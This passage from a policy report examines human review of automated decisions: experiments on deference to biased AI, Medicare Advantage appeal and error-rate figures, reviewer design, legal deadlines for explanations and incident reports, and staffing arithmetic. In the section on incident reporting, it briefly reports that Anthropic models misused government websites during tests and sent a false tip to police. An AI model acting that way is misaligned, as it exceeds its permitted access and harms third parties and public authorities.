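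Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI they tended to favour women, but with a generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals did not defer much to either kind of model. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. A reviewer who often overrules a model can therefore still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction changes the overall results across many decisions. In another hiring experiment, cited in *BiasLab* (2026), people followed a race-biased AI much more closely, picking the candidates it favoured up to 90% of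 the time.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser, and whether they follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. Participants in the Netherlands played school board members who had to choose which of three teachers to dismiss. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation and a score that supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. In the last two experiments, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one.

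| Share who let the lowest-scoring teacher go | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch surname | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan surname | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens trusted the algorithm about as much as the consultants, and civil servants trusted it less. The evidence for selective adherence is thin. The gap of 3.7 percentage points among citizens is statistically significant in a test for an effect in the predicted direction only (p = 0.042), but not in the usual test for an effect in either direction (p = 0.083). The gap was reversed among civil servants, who took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality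 as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, and nobody knows how long such an effect lasts.

In all three experiments, roughly nine in ten participants or more disregarded the score when a written evaluation in front of them contradicted it. This may be the most useful result for complaints, because an applicant who sends her contract with her complaint puts a recruiter in a similar position. The participants had an easier task, though, because they lost nothing by disagreeing with the score and had no earlier decision to defend.

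*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which used data from a real recruitment platform, also suggests that people can improve on AI. Recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer to both sexes than those from AI alone, and fairer still when they deliberated more.

None of these experiments tested review after a complaint. Gaudeul and colleagues distinguish between checking an AI suggestion before anyone acts on it and checking a decision on appeal, but they tested only the first. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) comes closer, with 27 real appeals on an e-commerce platform, 19 of which succeeded. The successful appeals took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the others. This may mean that reviewers find errors when they investigate further, or only that they need more evidence to justify a reversal. It is hard to tell which from 27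 cases and no experiment.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Far more data is available from American health insurance on what happens after people complain. Medicare Advantage plans require doctors to get approval, known as prior authorisation, before providing many expensive treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiles figures on denials and appeals.

Medicare Advantage plans decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. The reversal rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

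In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). These newer figures don't show that first decisions or appeals changed between the two years. They leave out smaller insurers, the reversal rate excludes urgent requests, and KFF weighted the results by each plan's enrolment. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals.

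Reviewers who simply trusted the first decision would not reverse two-thirds or four-fifths of the denials that reach them, so these figures are the best evidence that review after a complaint changes outcomes. They are weaker evidence that reviewers find errors, because a plan can have other reasons to reverse a denial. The doctor may have left a document out of the first request and supplied it on appeal. The plan may also reverse a denial because upholding it would hurt the plan's public star rating if the independent review entity then disagreed.

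Insurers without this pressure reverse denials less often. In 2025 the rate was 47% in managed care plans for Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither scheme automatically sends upheld denials to outside reviewers. The health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic referral may lead Medicare Advantage plans to look more closely at first appeals. But patients and treatments differ between the schemes, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from referral.

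Nobody outside the insurers knows how many of these denials involved AI, because insurers do not have to report which denials it influenced. They use AI to review requests, and KFF thinks it partly explains why the median decision now takes about a day. Under a bill before Congress, Medicare Advantage plans would have to tell the health secretary how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI, and the secretary would publish the figures. Without such data, the appeal figures can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than the staff it assists or replaces.

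### What the reversal rate leaves out

As with the social media disputes, the reversal rate is not the error rate, because nobody has reviewed the denials that people accepted. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the reversal rate and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong is

e = ar + (1 − a)u

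With the 2024 figures, ar is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%. Unappealed denials made up 88.5% of the total. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was right (u = 0), to 97.8%, if every one was wrong (u = 1). That is about 380,000 to about four million wrong denials.

Neither extreme is likely. Doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, which would make u lower than r. But very sick patients may lack the strength to appeal, and a busy doctor may let a wrong denial of a cheap treatment stand. If 20% of the unappealed denials were wrong, 27% of all denials would be wrong. If half of the unappealed denials were wrong, the total would be 54%.

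KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) includes the figures that federal inspectors published for each of three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column of the table applies the formula to these figures.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
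| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

Plans' minimum error rates are 17% for nursing facility denials and 13% for long-term care hospital denials. The difference looks much larger if we consider only how often appeals succeed, because that ignores that people appeal nursing facility denials only half as often. The true error rate could be higher for long-term care hospitals.

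The ranges hold only if reviewers are always right. If half of the 2024 reversals had nothing to do with error, the minimum falls from 9.3% to 4.6%. If reviewers also upheld some wrong denials, the maximum rises above 97.8%. A denial based on an incomplete file is still an error by Freiesleben and colleagues' definition, because the true facts supported approval, but a reviewer who reverses it after the missing document arrives hasn't shown any skill in finding errors.

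A modest sample would greatly reduce this uncertainty. Suppose a regulator picks 400 unappealed denials at random, obtains the complete medical records and finds that 80 were wrong. The estimate of u would then be 20%, give or take about four percentage points, and the estimated share of all denials that were wrong would be 27%, give or take 3.5 points. An employer could do the same with rejected applicants who never asked for a review.

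### Choosing and equipping reviewers

The experiments support several ways to improve reviews, although most still need to be tested on real complaints. One of the simplest is to show reviewers the original evidence before the AI's answer. Asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. In the hiring case, the recruiter would read the CV and contract, write down the months of experience, and only then open the tool's record. The difference between the recruiter's 14 months and the tool's 4 would then be hard to ignore.

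Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is unlikely to solve everything. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised trial in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. Deciding first also doesn't help a recruiter who misreads the dates in the same way as the tool, so the recruiter should read the applicant's explanation early in the review.

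Evidence must also be easy to check. People defer more to AI as its output gets harder to check, and an explanation of the output can increase their trust in a wrong answer. A better aid points to the passage that proves or disproves a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a creditor has met the legal requirements to win a case that the debtor did not contest. The assistant cited evidence for each requirement, and its users were 6.0% more accurate and took over 25% less time. This result supports a narrower ban on AI during reviews than Colorado's.

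Reviewers need enough time to use the evidence, but no study gives a minimum time. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but made larger errors when they did. In Beck's experiment, workers who spent longer caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. An employer should therefore allow time for particular steps, such as opening the CV and reading the contract, instead of just setting a longer target per case.

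The paperwork can also push a reviewer towards one answer. Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers made fewer corrections, including fewer mistaken ones, so their accuracy did not fall. But a recruiter who must write a page to reinstate someone and only click a button to confirm a rejection has a reason to confirm, so both outcomes should require the same form.

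Giving reviewers the power to overrule a system does little if they are afraid to use it. The EDPS notes that people may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. In follow-up interviews and workshops, the professionals in Gaudeul's study said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Colorado's draft rules against interference and retaliation address the fear, but employers would also have to say in writing that a correct reversal counts as good work.

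The choice of reviewer also matters. Experience gave radiologists and pathologists some protection against AI errors, and workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. The sceptics in Beck's study also rejected more correct figures, so an employer that hired only sceptics would get more false alarms. Bonuses for accuracy made no clear difference, perhaps because workers were already trying or because £0.75 was too small.

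Reviewers may not improve through practice alone. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals in Gaudeul's study complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

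An organisation can measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting known errors among copies of closed cases and counting how many each reviewer catches. With 50 planted errors and a catch rate near 44%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a poor reviewer from a good one but not to rank a whole team. The Home Office could use the same method to test whether its asylum caseworkers notice when a summary is wrong.

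## How soon must an organisation respond?

A reviewer who spots the misread dates can get the applicant an interview only while the job is still open. Most laws on automated decisions set some kind of deadline, but the deadlines are counted from different events, and many of the laws require only an explanation or an acknowledgement by then.

The table lists the main deadlines in the EU, the UK and the US. The first eleven rows cover duties to affected people, and the last five cover duties to authorities.

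| Law | Who owes the response | To whom | Starting event | Time allowed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 12(3) | Organisation that controls the data | Person who made a request | Receipt of the request | One month to report the action taken; up to two more if requests are complex or numerous | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer | Person with an adverse outcome | The decision | 30 days for the explanation; no limit in the statute for the human review | Starts 1 January 2027; court order has put enforcement on hold |
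| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platform | Worker | Receipt of a request for review | Two weeks for a reasoned written reply | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisation that controls the data | Person who complained | Receipt of the complaint | 30 days to acknowledge; outcome "without undue delay" | In force since June 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platform | User | Receipt of the complaint | No fixed limit: "timely" | In force |
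| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | External dispute body | User and platform | Receipt of the complaint | 90 days; up to 180 for very complex disputes | In force |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Credit bureau | Person disputing a record | Receipt of the dispute | 30 days to reinvestigate; 45 in some cases | In force |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules | Lender | Applicant | Receipt of a completed application | 30 days to give notice of the decision | In force |
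| Medicare Advantage rules | Insurer | Patient | Receipt of an appeal | 30 days for treatment not yet given; 72 hours if urgent | In force |
| California automated-decision rules | Business | Consumer | Receipt of a request for information about the decision | 45 days; up to 90 with an extension | Duties start 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | Request for an explanation | No fixed limit | Little effect before December 2027 |
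| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority | Awareness of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Little effect before December 2027 |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Provider that signed the code | EU AI Office | Awareness that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In use since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developer of the most advanced models | State emergency office | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
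| New York RAISE Act | Large developer of the most advanced models | State office | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| White House requirement | AI companies | Federal government | The incident | "Immediately" | Announced 9 October 2026; no stated penalties |

The EU's general-purpose AI code is voluntary and applies to companies that build models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots. Its incident deadlines apply only to the most capable models. Neither these deadlines nor the two state laws on advanced models would cover the vendor of an ordinary hiring tool.

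### Dates for regulators, "timely" answers for people

Legislators have been more willing to set deadlines for reporting AI failures to regulators than for answering the people affected. Article 73 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's updated text, gives providers 2, 10 or 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. Article 86, in the same chapter, gives people a right to an explanation but sets no time limit for it.

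Colorado's act gives organisations 30 days to provide the explanation but sets no deadline for finishing the human review. The rules may set one. The Chamber of Commerce's September comments on the August draft referred to a 45-day review, but the state has since revised the draft. For correcting a false record, the act refers to the state's privacy law, which allows 45 days and one 45-day extension.

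The British act is weaker still, because it sets no fixed deadline for an answer. A rejected job applicant who complains that an employer misused her data could wait 30 days for an acknowledgement and still not be told when to expect an answer. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act also sets no fixed deadline. It requires a "timely" answer, which could mean two days to a user and two months to a platform.

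Older laws on credit and health insurance don't fit this pattern. An American credit bureau must finish its reinvestigation within 30 days and delete anything it can't verify. For example, if a borrower disputes a court record that belongs to someone with the same name, the bureau must remove it unless someone confirms that it is hers. Medicare Advantage plans must decide an appeal by a fixed date or send it to the independent reviewer. The newer Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to reply to a request for review, and it gives them two weeks to correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights.

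The GDPR's one-month limit covers requests for human intervention under Article 22, but what it requires within that time is "information on action taken". The sensible reading is that the employer must finish the review by then or explain why it needs an extension. An employer might still argue that appointing a reviewer counts as action.

The pattern holds for laws written specifically about AI and is much weaker in other laws. One likely reason is that few organisations have run a review process for AI decisions, whereas credit bureaus and insurers have handled disputes for decades, so legislators had some idea how long those take.

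The comparison is also a little unfair to the newer laws, because most deadlines for authorities cover only a first report. Article 73 of the AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete report and finish it later. It requires the provider to investigate "without delay" but sets no number of days, so a regulator may wait as long as an applicant does to learn the cause, although the regulator can demand documents in the meantime. The general-purpose AI code is stricter, requiring updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

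Most wrong decisions, probably including the applicant's, also never trigger a report to an authority.

Colorado's first AI law, as amended by the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, would also have given developers ninety days to disclose known risks of algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed the law before it took effect.

The White House requirement sets no deadline in hours or days. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement by the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. The task force told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". It also demanded that Anthropic, whose models had misused government websites during tests, give "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public".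 This second demand covers affected organisations, which most incident-reporting laws leave out.

As Curi and colleagues point out, the task force didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to disclose. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but cites no statute. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Until there is a process that defines which event starts the reporting period, a company can't know whether a report three days after discovery counts as immediate.

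### When the clock starts

A 15-day deadline can allow a wait of several months if it runs from when the company becomes aware of the error. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer counts at least three clocks in the case. A company in that position could meet the 15-day deadline even though the police had the false tip for more than two months.

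A deadline that runs from when a provider becomes aware of an incident is fair in that nobody can report what they don't know, but it also rewards companies for not looking. A provider that checks its logs every night will discover more incidents, and so have to file more reports, than one that checks twice a year. A legislator could instead run the deadline from when the provider knew or should have known about the incident, which would make poor monitoring a weaker excuse.

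New York's 72-hour deadline can fall after California's 15-day deadline because it starts later. Suppose an alarm goes off on 1 March and engineers confirm on 20 March that there was a critical safety incident. New York's deadline would be 23 March. California's would be 16 March if a court decided that the developer had discovered the incident on the day of the alarm.

Article 73 doesn't make clear whether a vendor's 15-day reporting deadline can start running before the vendor knows about an incident. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose an employer recognises a serious incident on 1 June and tells the vendor on 12 June. The vendor must report by 16 June if the employer's knowledge counts, or by 27 June if only its own does. The phrase about the deployer may apply only when the deployer has to make the report itself, for instance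 because it can't reach the provider.

For affected people, the main question is whether the deadline runs from the decision or from their request. Colorado's deadline for explaining a decision runs from the decision itself, which protects people who don't suspect an error. But the employer controls when it decides, and one that leaves an application "under consideration" until the applicant gives up might argue that it never made a decision. American credit law largely avoids this problem by starting its 30-day deadline when the lender receives a completed application, so the lender can't extend the deadline by delaying the decision.

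A deadline that runs from the date of a request, such as the GDPR's one month, doesn't help people who don't know they can make a request. So a fixed deadline for explanations has some value even if the law sets none for reviews.

The separate periods also add up. Suppose a Colorado employer rejects the applicant on 1 March 2027 and sends the explanation on the last permitted day, 31 March. She takes a week to find her contract and asks for a review on 7 April. If the review takes 45 days, she gets the result on 22 May, 82 days after the rejection. A delivery rider whose platform suspends his account on 1 March should get written reasons that day at the latest. If he asks for a review the same day, the platform must reply by 15 March.

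People can also dispute the date on which notice was given. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft counted the explanation as delivered when the deployer emailed or posted it to the person's last known address. A letter posted on day 30 would be on time even if it arrived on day 34 or went to a flat the person had left. To reduce the risk of people missing the explanation, the draft required deployers to use two channels, such as email and post, if they had both. A second channel might have helped the Michigan claimants who never saw their fraud questionnaires.

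The same draft set different deadlines for providing further information, such as the tool's name and the sources of the data, depending on how a person asked for it. A deployer had to provide it at once to someone who followed a link or phoned, but had ten business days to answer a letter or an email. Someone without reliable internet access who wrote a letter could therefore wait two calendar weeks or more for information that others could read immediately.

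### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

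According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which set out how high-risk systems are classified, the requirements for them and the duties of the companies involved. Articles 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Articles 73 and 86 have little to apply to in practice. Article 73 binds providers of "high-risk AI systems", and Article 86 covers decisions based on such systems, but the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk don't start until December 2027. The most natural reading is that an applicant can't demand an Article 86 explanation before then. She could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, which already includes recruitment. That argument is weak because the annex has no effect without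 the postponed classification rules.

The delay also covers deployers' duty to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident, because Article 26, which sets out that duty, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Even if Article 73 bound the vendor today, the employer would have no duty under the act to tell the vendor what it had seen.

Some people will wait well beyond 2027. Cooley explains that if a type of system was lawfully on the market before the start date, companies can keep supplying it without new obligations as long as its design doesn't materially change. A vendor could therefore keep selling a hiring tool from 2026, and might avoid a major redesign because that would trigger the full rules. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so people whose benefits depend on an AI system may wait longest.

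The delay doesn't affect providers of general-purpose models, whose obligations began in August 2025. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable models.

For high-risk systems, no final guidance on Article 73 existed when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline in the summer of 2026. The act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission instead published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). Most companies will not need the guidance until December 2027, but the final version should define when a provider becomes "aware", because every deadline in Article 73 depends on it.

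American states have kept to their timetable so far. The automated-decision rules in California and Colorado both start on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Colorado's date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules by then. Those rules were adopted in November, which left businesses about six weeks to prepare.

Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, which would have moved the start to late 2027. The department replied that it would concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that a policy statement doesn't bind anyone and that the department hadn't defined either term. The request for more time is reasonable for the reviews, because an employer can't train an independent reviewer quickly. It is less persuasive for the explanation letters, since the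 legislature passed the 30-day limit in May.

### The case for short deadlines

The simplest argument for a short deadline is that many remedies lose value quickly. A rider who wins his account back after three months has still gone three months without that income, and back payments may come too late to stop an eviction.

Delay also increases the number of people affected. Suppose the vendor's customers together screen 2,000 applications a week and the date fault wrongly rejects 1% of them. If the vendor repairs the fault after two weeks, it will have wrongly rejected 40 people. If the repair takes thirteen weeks, the total will be 260. This supports a short deadline for individual reviews only if the reviewer has to tell the vendor what went wrong.

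Evidence also disappears with time, as vendors update their tools and recruiters forget cases.

Opponents reply that haste produces bad reviews, and Rosbach and colleagues' results on time pressure give them some support. An organisation with too few reviewers can also meet any deadline by confirming every decision. Meta refused Jasmine Ault's appeal within minutes, which would satisfy every limit in the table, and a regulator that measured only speed would count that as a success.

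The people affected sometimes need more time too. The applicant might have to ask a former employer for proof of her employment dates, and a two-week limit would hurt her if the review ended before the proof arrived. To allow for this, American credit law gives the bureau up to 15 more days, for a maximum of 45, to consider relevant new information that the consumer sends during the first 30. Such a cap would also partly address the Chamber of Commerce's worry about people who keep sending documents to prolong a review.

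Very short deadlines for reports to authorities create a different problem. A company with two days to report may write as little as its lawyers will allow. Hoefer warns that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Article 73's two stages address this well, because the first report can be limited to what happened and a fuller one can follow when the engineers know more.

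The consequence of missing a deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. A credit bureau that can't verify a record in time must delete it, and a Medicare plan that misses its deadline loses control of the case. In Colorado, a deployer that carelessly misses the 30-day deadline will usually get a notice from the attorney general and then 60 days to fix the violation. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, but Crenshaw wants "knowing or repeated" to cover only systemic or uncorrected failures. If the state agreed, a deployer could send a few explanations months late without penalty.

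For some decisions, a default result in the person's favour would give the organisation a stronger incentive to respond on time. If an employer didn't finish a review in time, the applicant could automatically go through to the interview stage. The same rule would be dangerous for a disputed Instagram account, because a thief would get the account whenever Meta missed the deadline.

### Deadlines graded by harm

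No organisation can treat every complaint as urgent, so many laws set shorter deadlines for more serious harm. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The general-purpose AI code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

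Article 73 allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. One possible reason for the difference is that a disrupted network may still be endangering people, while it can take longer to work out whether software contributed to a death. Ten days is the maximum, and the provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause.

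Article 73 also applies the two-day limit to "widespread infringement", which means breaches of laws protecting individuals that harm people across several member states. A discriminatory hiring tool might therefore fall under the 15-day limit if one firm used it, but under the two-day limit if it was used throughout the EU. This is a sensible way to account for scale, but it works only if someone has already noticed that the cases are related.

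Grading deadlines by urgency can spare a Medicare Advantage patient weeks of waiting. In the ordinary process, the insurer has 30 days to decide an appeal about treatment that the patient is waiting for. If the patient loses, the independent reviewer has another 30 days, so the patient could wait 60 days in total. In an urgent case, the insurer has 72 hours to decide and 24 more to forward the file, and the reviewer has 72 hours, for a total of seven days. Extensions can lengthen either process.

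Grading cases by urgency creates a dispute over who decides what is urgent. An insurer deciding this alone would have a reason to choose the slow process. Medicare's rules therefore require a plan to use the fast process if a doctor says that waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. Job applicants and account holders have no equivalent of the doctor, so a law could instead list urgent situations in advance, such as the loss of housing or a main income, and leave only unusual cases to the organisation.

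The most serious cases are also not always the most urgent. Missing out on one job is less serious than losing a home, but the applicant's chance may disappear in ten days, while an eviction may take months. A better rule would require an answer before the harm becomes permanent, and always within a fixed limit. If an employer rejects an applicant on 1 March and plans interviews for 20 March, it would have to finish the review by 19 March. It should also have to leave a minimum period between rejections and interviews, or it could avoid reviews by interviewing the next day.

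### Suspending the decision during review

Legislators could also make waiting less harmful by requiring existing benefits or services to continue until the review ends. Medicaid generally works this way. The state must normally give ten days' notice before it ends or reduces someone's benefits. If the person asks for a hearing before the change takes effect, the state usually has to keep paying until the decision. Similarly, a Medicare hospital patient who appeals against discharge in time pays only the usual patient charges for the extra days until noon on the day after the reviewer decides.

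If an agency decides to stop someone's benefits, suspending that decision during a review gives the agency a reason to hurry, because it must keep paying until the review ends. If benefits stop at once, the agency saves money during a slow review and the claimant goes without. Suspension can therefore serve some of the purpose of a short deadline, with less pressure to decide before the evidence arrives.

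Suspending a decision during an inquiry costs money if the decision was right. Take 100 families from HMRC's child benefit rollout, each with one child and receiving the 2025–26 rate of £26.05 a week. Suppose 38 were ineligible, in line with the share HMRC confirmed, and the other 62 were eligible. Continuing every payment during a four-week inquiry would give about £4,000 to ineligible families, which HMRC could try to recover. Stopping every payment would withhold about £6,500 from eligible families. With matches this unreliable, suspending the decision to stop payments is clearly the better choice. If 95% of the matches were right, the case for suspending it would depend more on how badly the few eligible families would suffer without the money.

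Medicaid lets states reclaim the cost of continued benefits from people who lose their hearings, so someone with a good case but no savings may decide not to take that risk. A state could limit repayment to people who gave false information.

A decision can be suspended only if the person affected is told before it takes effect. Colorado's explanation can arrive up to 30 days after the decision, and by then a landlord may have let the flat to someone else. The August draft's duty to delay an adverse outcome would then come too late. For decisions that take something away, the law should require notice first, as Medicaid does, unless waiting would put others at risk. For example, a platform shouldn't have to leave a hijacked account under the hijacker's control while it investigates.

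Refusals of something new are harder to suspend. Suspending a loan refusal doesn't give the applicant any money, and pausing a whole recruitment round would hurt other applicants who did nothing wrong. An employer could keep one interview slot free for people whose reviews succeed and carry on with the other interviews.

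## How many investigators does a timely response need?

An employer can finish a review before interviews start only if someone is free to do it. The number of reviewers a deployer needs depends on how many people ask for a review, how long each review takes and how much time each reviewer has:

reviewers = (requests per month × hours per case) ÷ (productive hours per reviewer × target utilisation)

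Productive hours are the hours left in a working month after holidays, sick leave, training and meetings. Utilisation is the share of those hours that the deployer plans to use for cases.

### From requests to reviewers

Suppose a large lender makes 20,000 adverse decisions a month and 5% of the borrowers contest them. At three hours each, those 1,000 requests take 3,000 hours to review. If a reviewer has 110 productive hours a month and the lender plans to fill 85% of them, it can count on 93.5 hours from each reviewer. Dividing 3,000 by 93.5 gives 32.1, so the lender needs 33 reviewers.

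This result depends heavily on guesses about how many borrowers contest the decision and how long each review takes. If 11.5% of borrowers contested it, the same share as for Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the lender would need 74 reviewers. If 5% contested it but each review took five hours, the lender would need 54. Better explanation letters may lead more people to ask for a review, so a lender that improves its letters should plan to hire more reviewers.

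These reviewers only decide individual cases, so the lender needs an investigation team as well.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, links the size of a queue to how long people spend in it:

open cases = arrival rate × average time to close

Little's law holds for averages over a period when the queue is neither growing nor shrinking. If 1,000 requests arrive each month and the lender closes them in 45 days on average, it will have about 1,500 open cases. If it has 3,000, the average is three months. A regulator could therefore use the number of monthly requests and the number of open cases to spot a lender that is missing a 45-day deadline, without opening any files.

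Waits grow sharply as utilisation approaches 100%, because reviewers can't save unused hours from quiet days and need spare time to clear the backlog from busy weeks. For one reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is h × u ÷ (1 − u), where h is the hours per case and u is utilisation. The table shows this wait for three-hour reviews, along with the wait when ten reviewers share a queue. The figures assume that requests arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others.

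| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 working hours | about 1 minute |
| 85% | 17 working hours | 1 working hour |
| 95% | 57 working hours | 5 working hours |
| 99% | 297 working hours | 29 working hours |

With 33 reviewers, the average wait would be about seven minutes. A large team can therefore cope with ordinary variation, and its main risks are losing staff and a sudden rise in requests. If seven of the 33 left, the other 26 would have 2,860 productive hours for 3,000 hours of work, and the backlog would grow by about 47 cases a month until the lender replaced someone.

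The staffing formula doesn't include a deadline, because 1,000 requests take 3,000 hours of work however long people wait. The deadline matters when requests surge. The 33 reviewers have 3,630 productive hours a month, 630 more than the usual requests take. If a news report prompted 1,000 extra requests, they would need nearly five months to clear them. The lender would need 13 more people to clear them in 45 days, or 53 more to clear them in two weeks.

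A look-back is a much larger surge. If the lender has to recheck 30,000 past decisions at one hour each, the same team would need about four years, working on nothing else. Finishing in three months takes 10,000 hours a month, or about 91 more people. If hiring and training take the first month, the lender needs 137 people for the other two.

Reducing the number of cases is usually easier than finding 137 people. If rerunning the stored applications, as in the hiring case, cut the number of cases from 30,000 to 6,000, then 19 extra people could finish in three months.

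### Staff and queues in the Dutch recovery operation

The recovery operation after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how this arithmetic works in practice. The tax authority had wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded repayment. An algorithm selected some of them for checks, but officials and harsh rules caused much of the harm, so the operation is evidence about large corrections in general rather than AI errors in particular. Parents had to register for it, which makes it more like handling a wave of complaints than searching old files.

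A recovery agency, UHT, gave each parent a quick first check and then a full assessment. The table's staff numbers come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of government answers to the lower house of parliament. The other figures come from the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

| Year | Full-time equivalent staff, end of January | Full assessments completed by December (running total) | Registered parents still waiting in December |
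|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 420 | 5,333 | 44,158 |
| 2022 | 1,092 | 20,435 | 38,982 |
| 2023 | 1,460 | 34,911 | 33,465 |
| 2024 | 2,122 | about 57,500 | about 11,800 |
| 2025 | 2,320 | 69,218 | 359 |

UHT's staffing peaked in January 2025, about three years after its queue was longest. The queue had formed almost at once. More than 31,000 parents had registered by April 2021, a few months after the agency had 420 staff, and it then spent years catching up.

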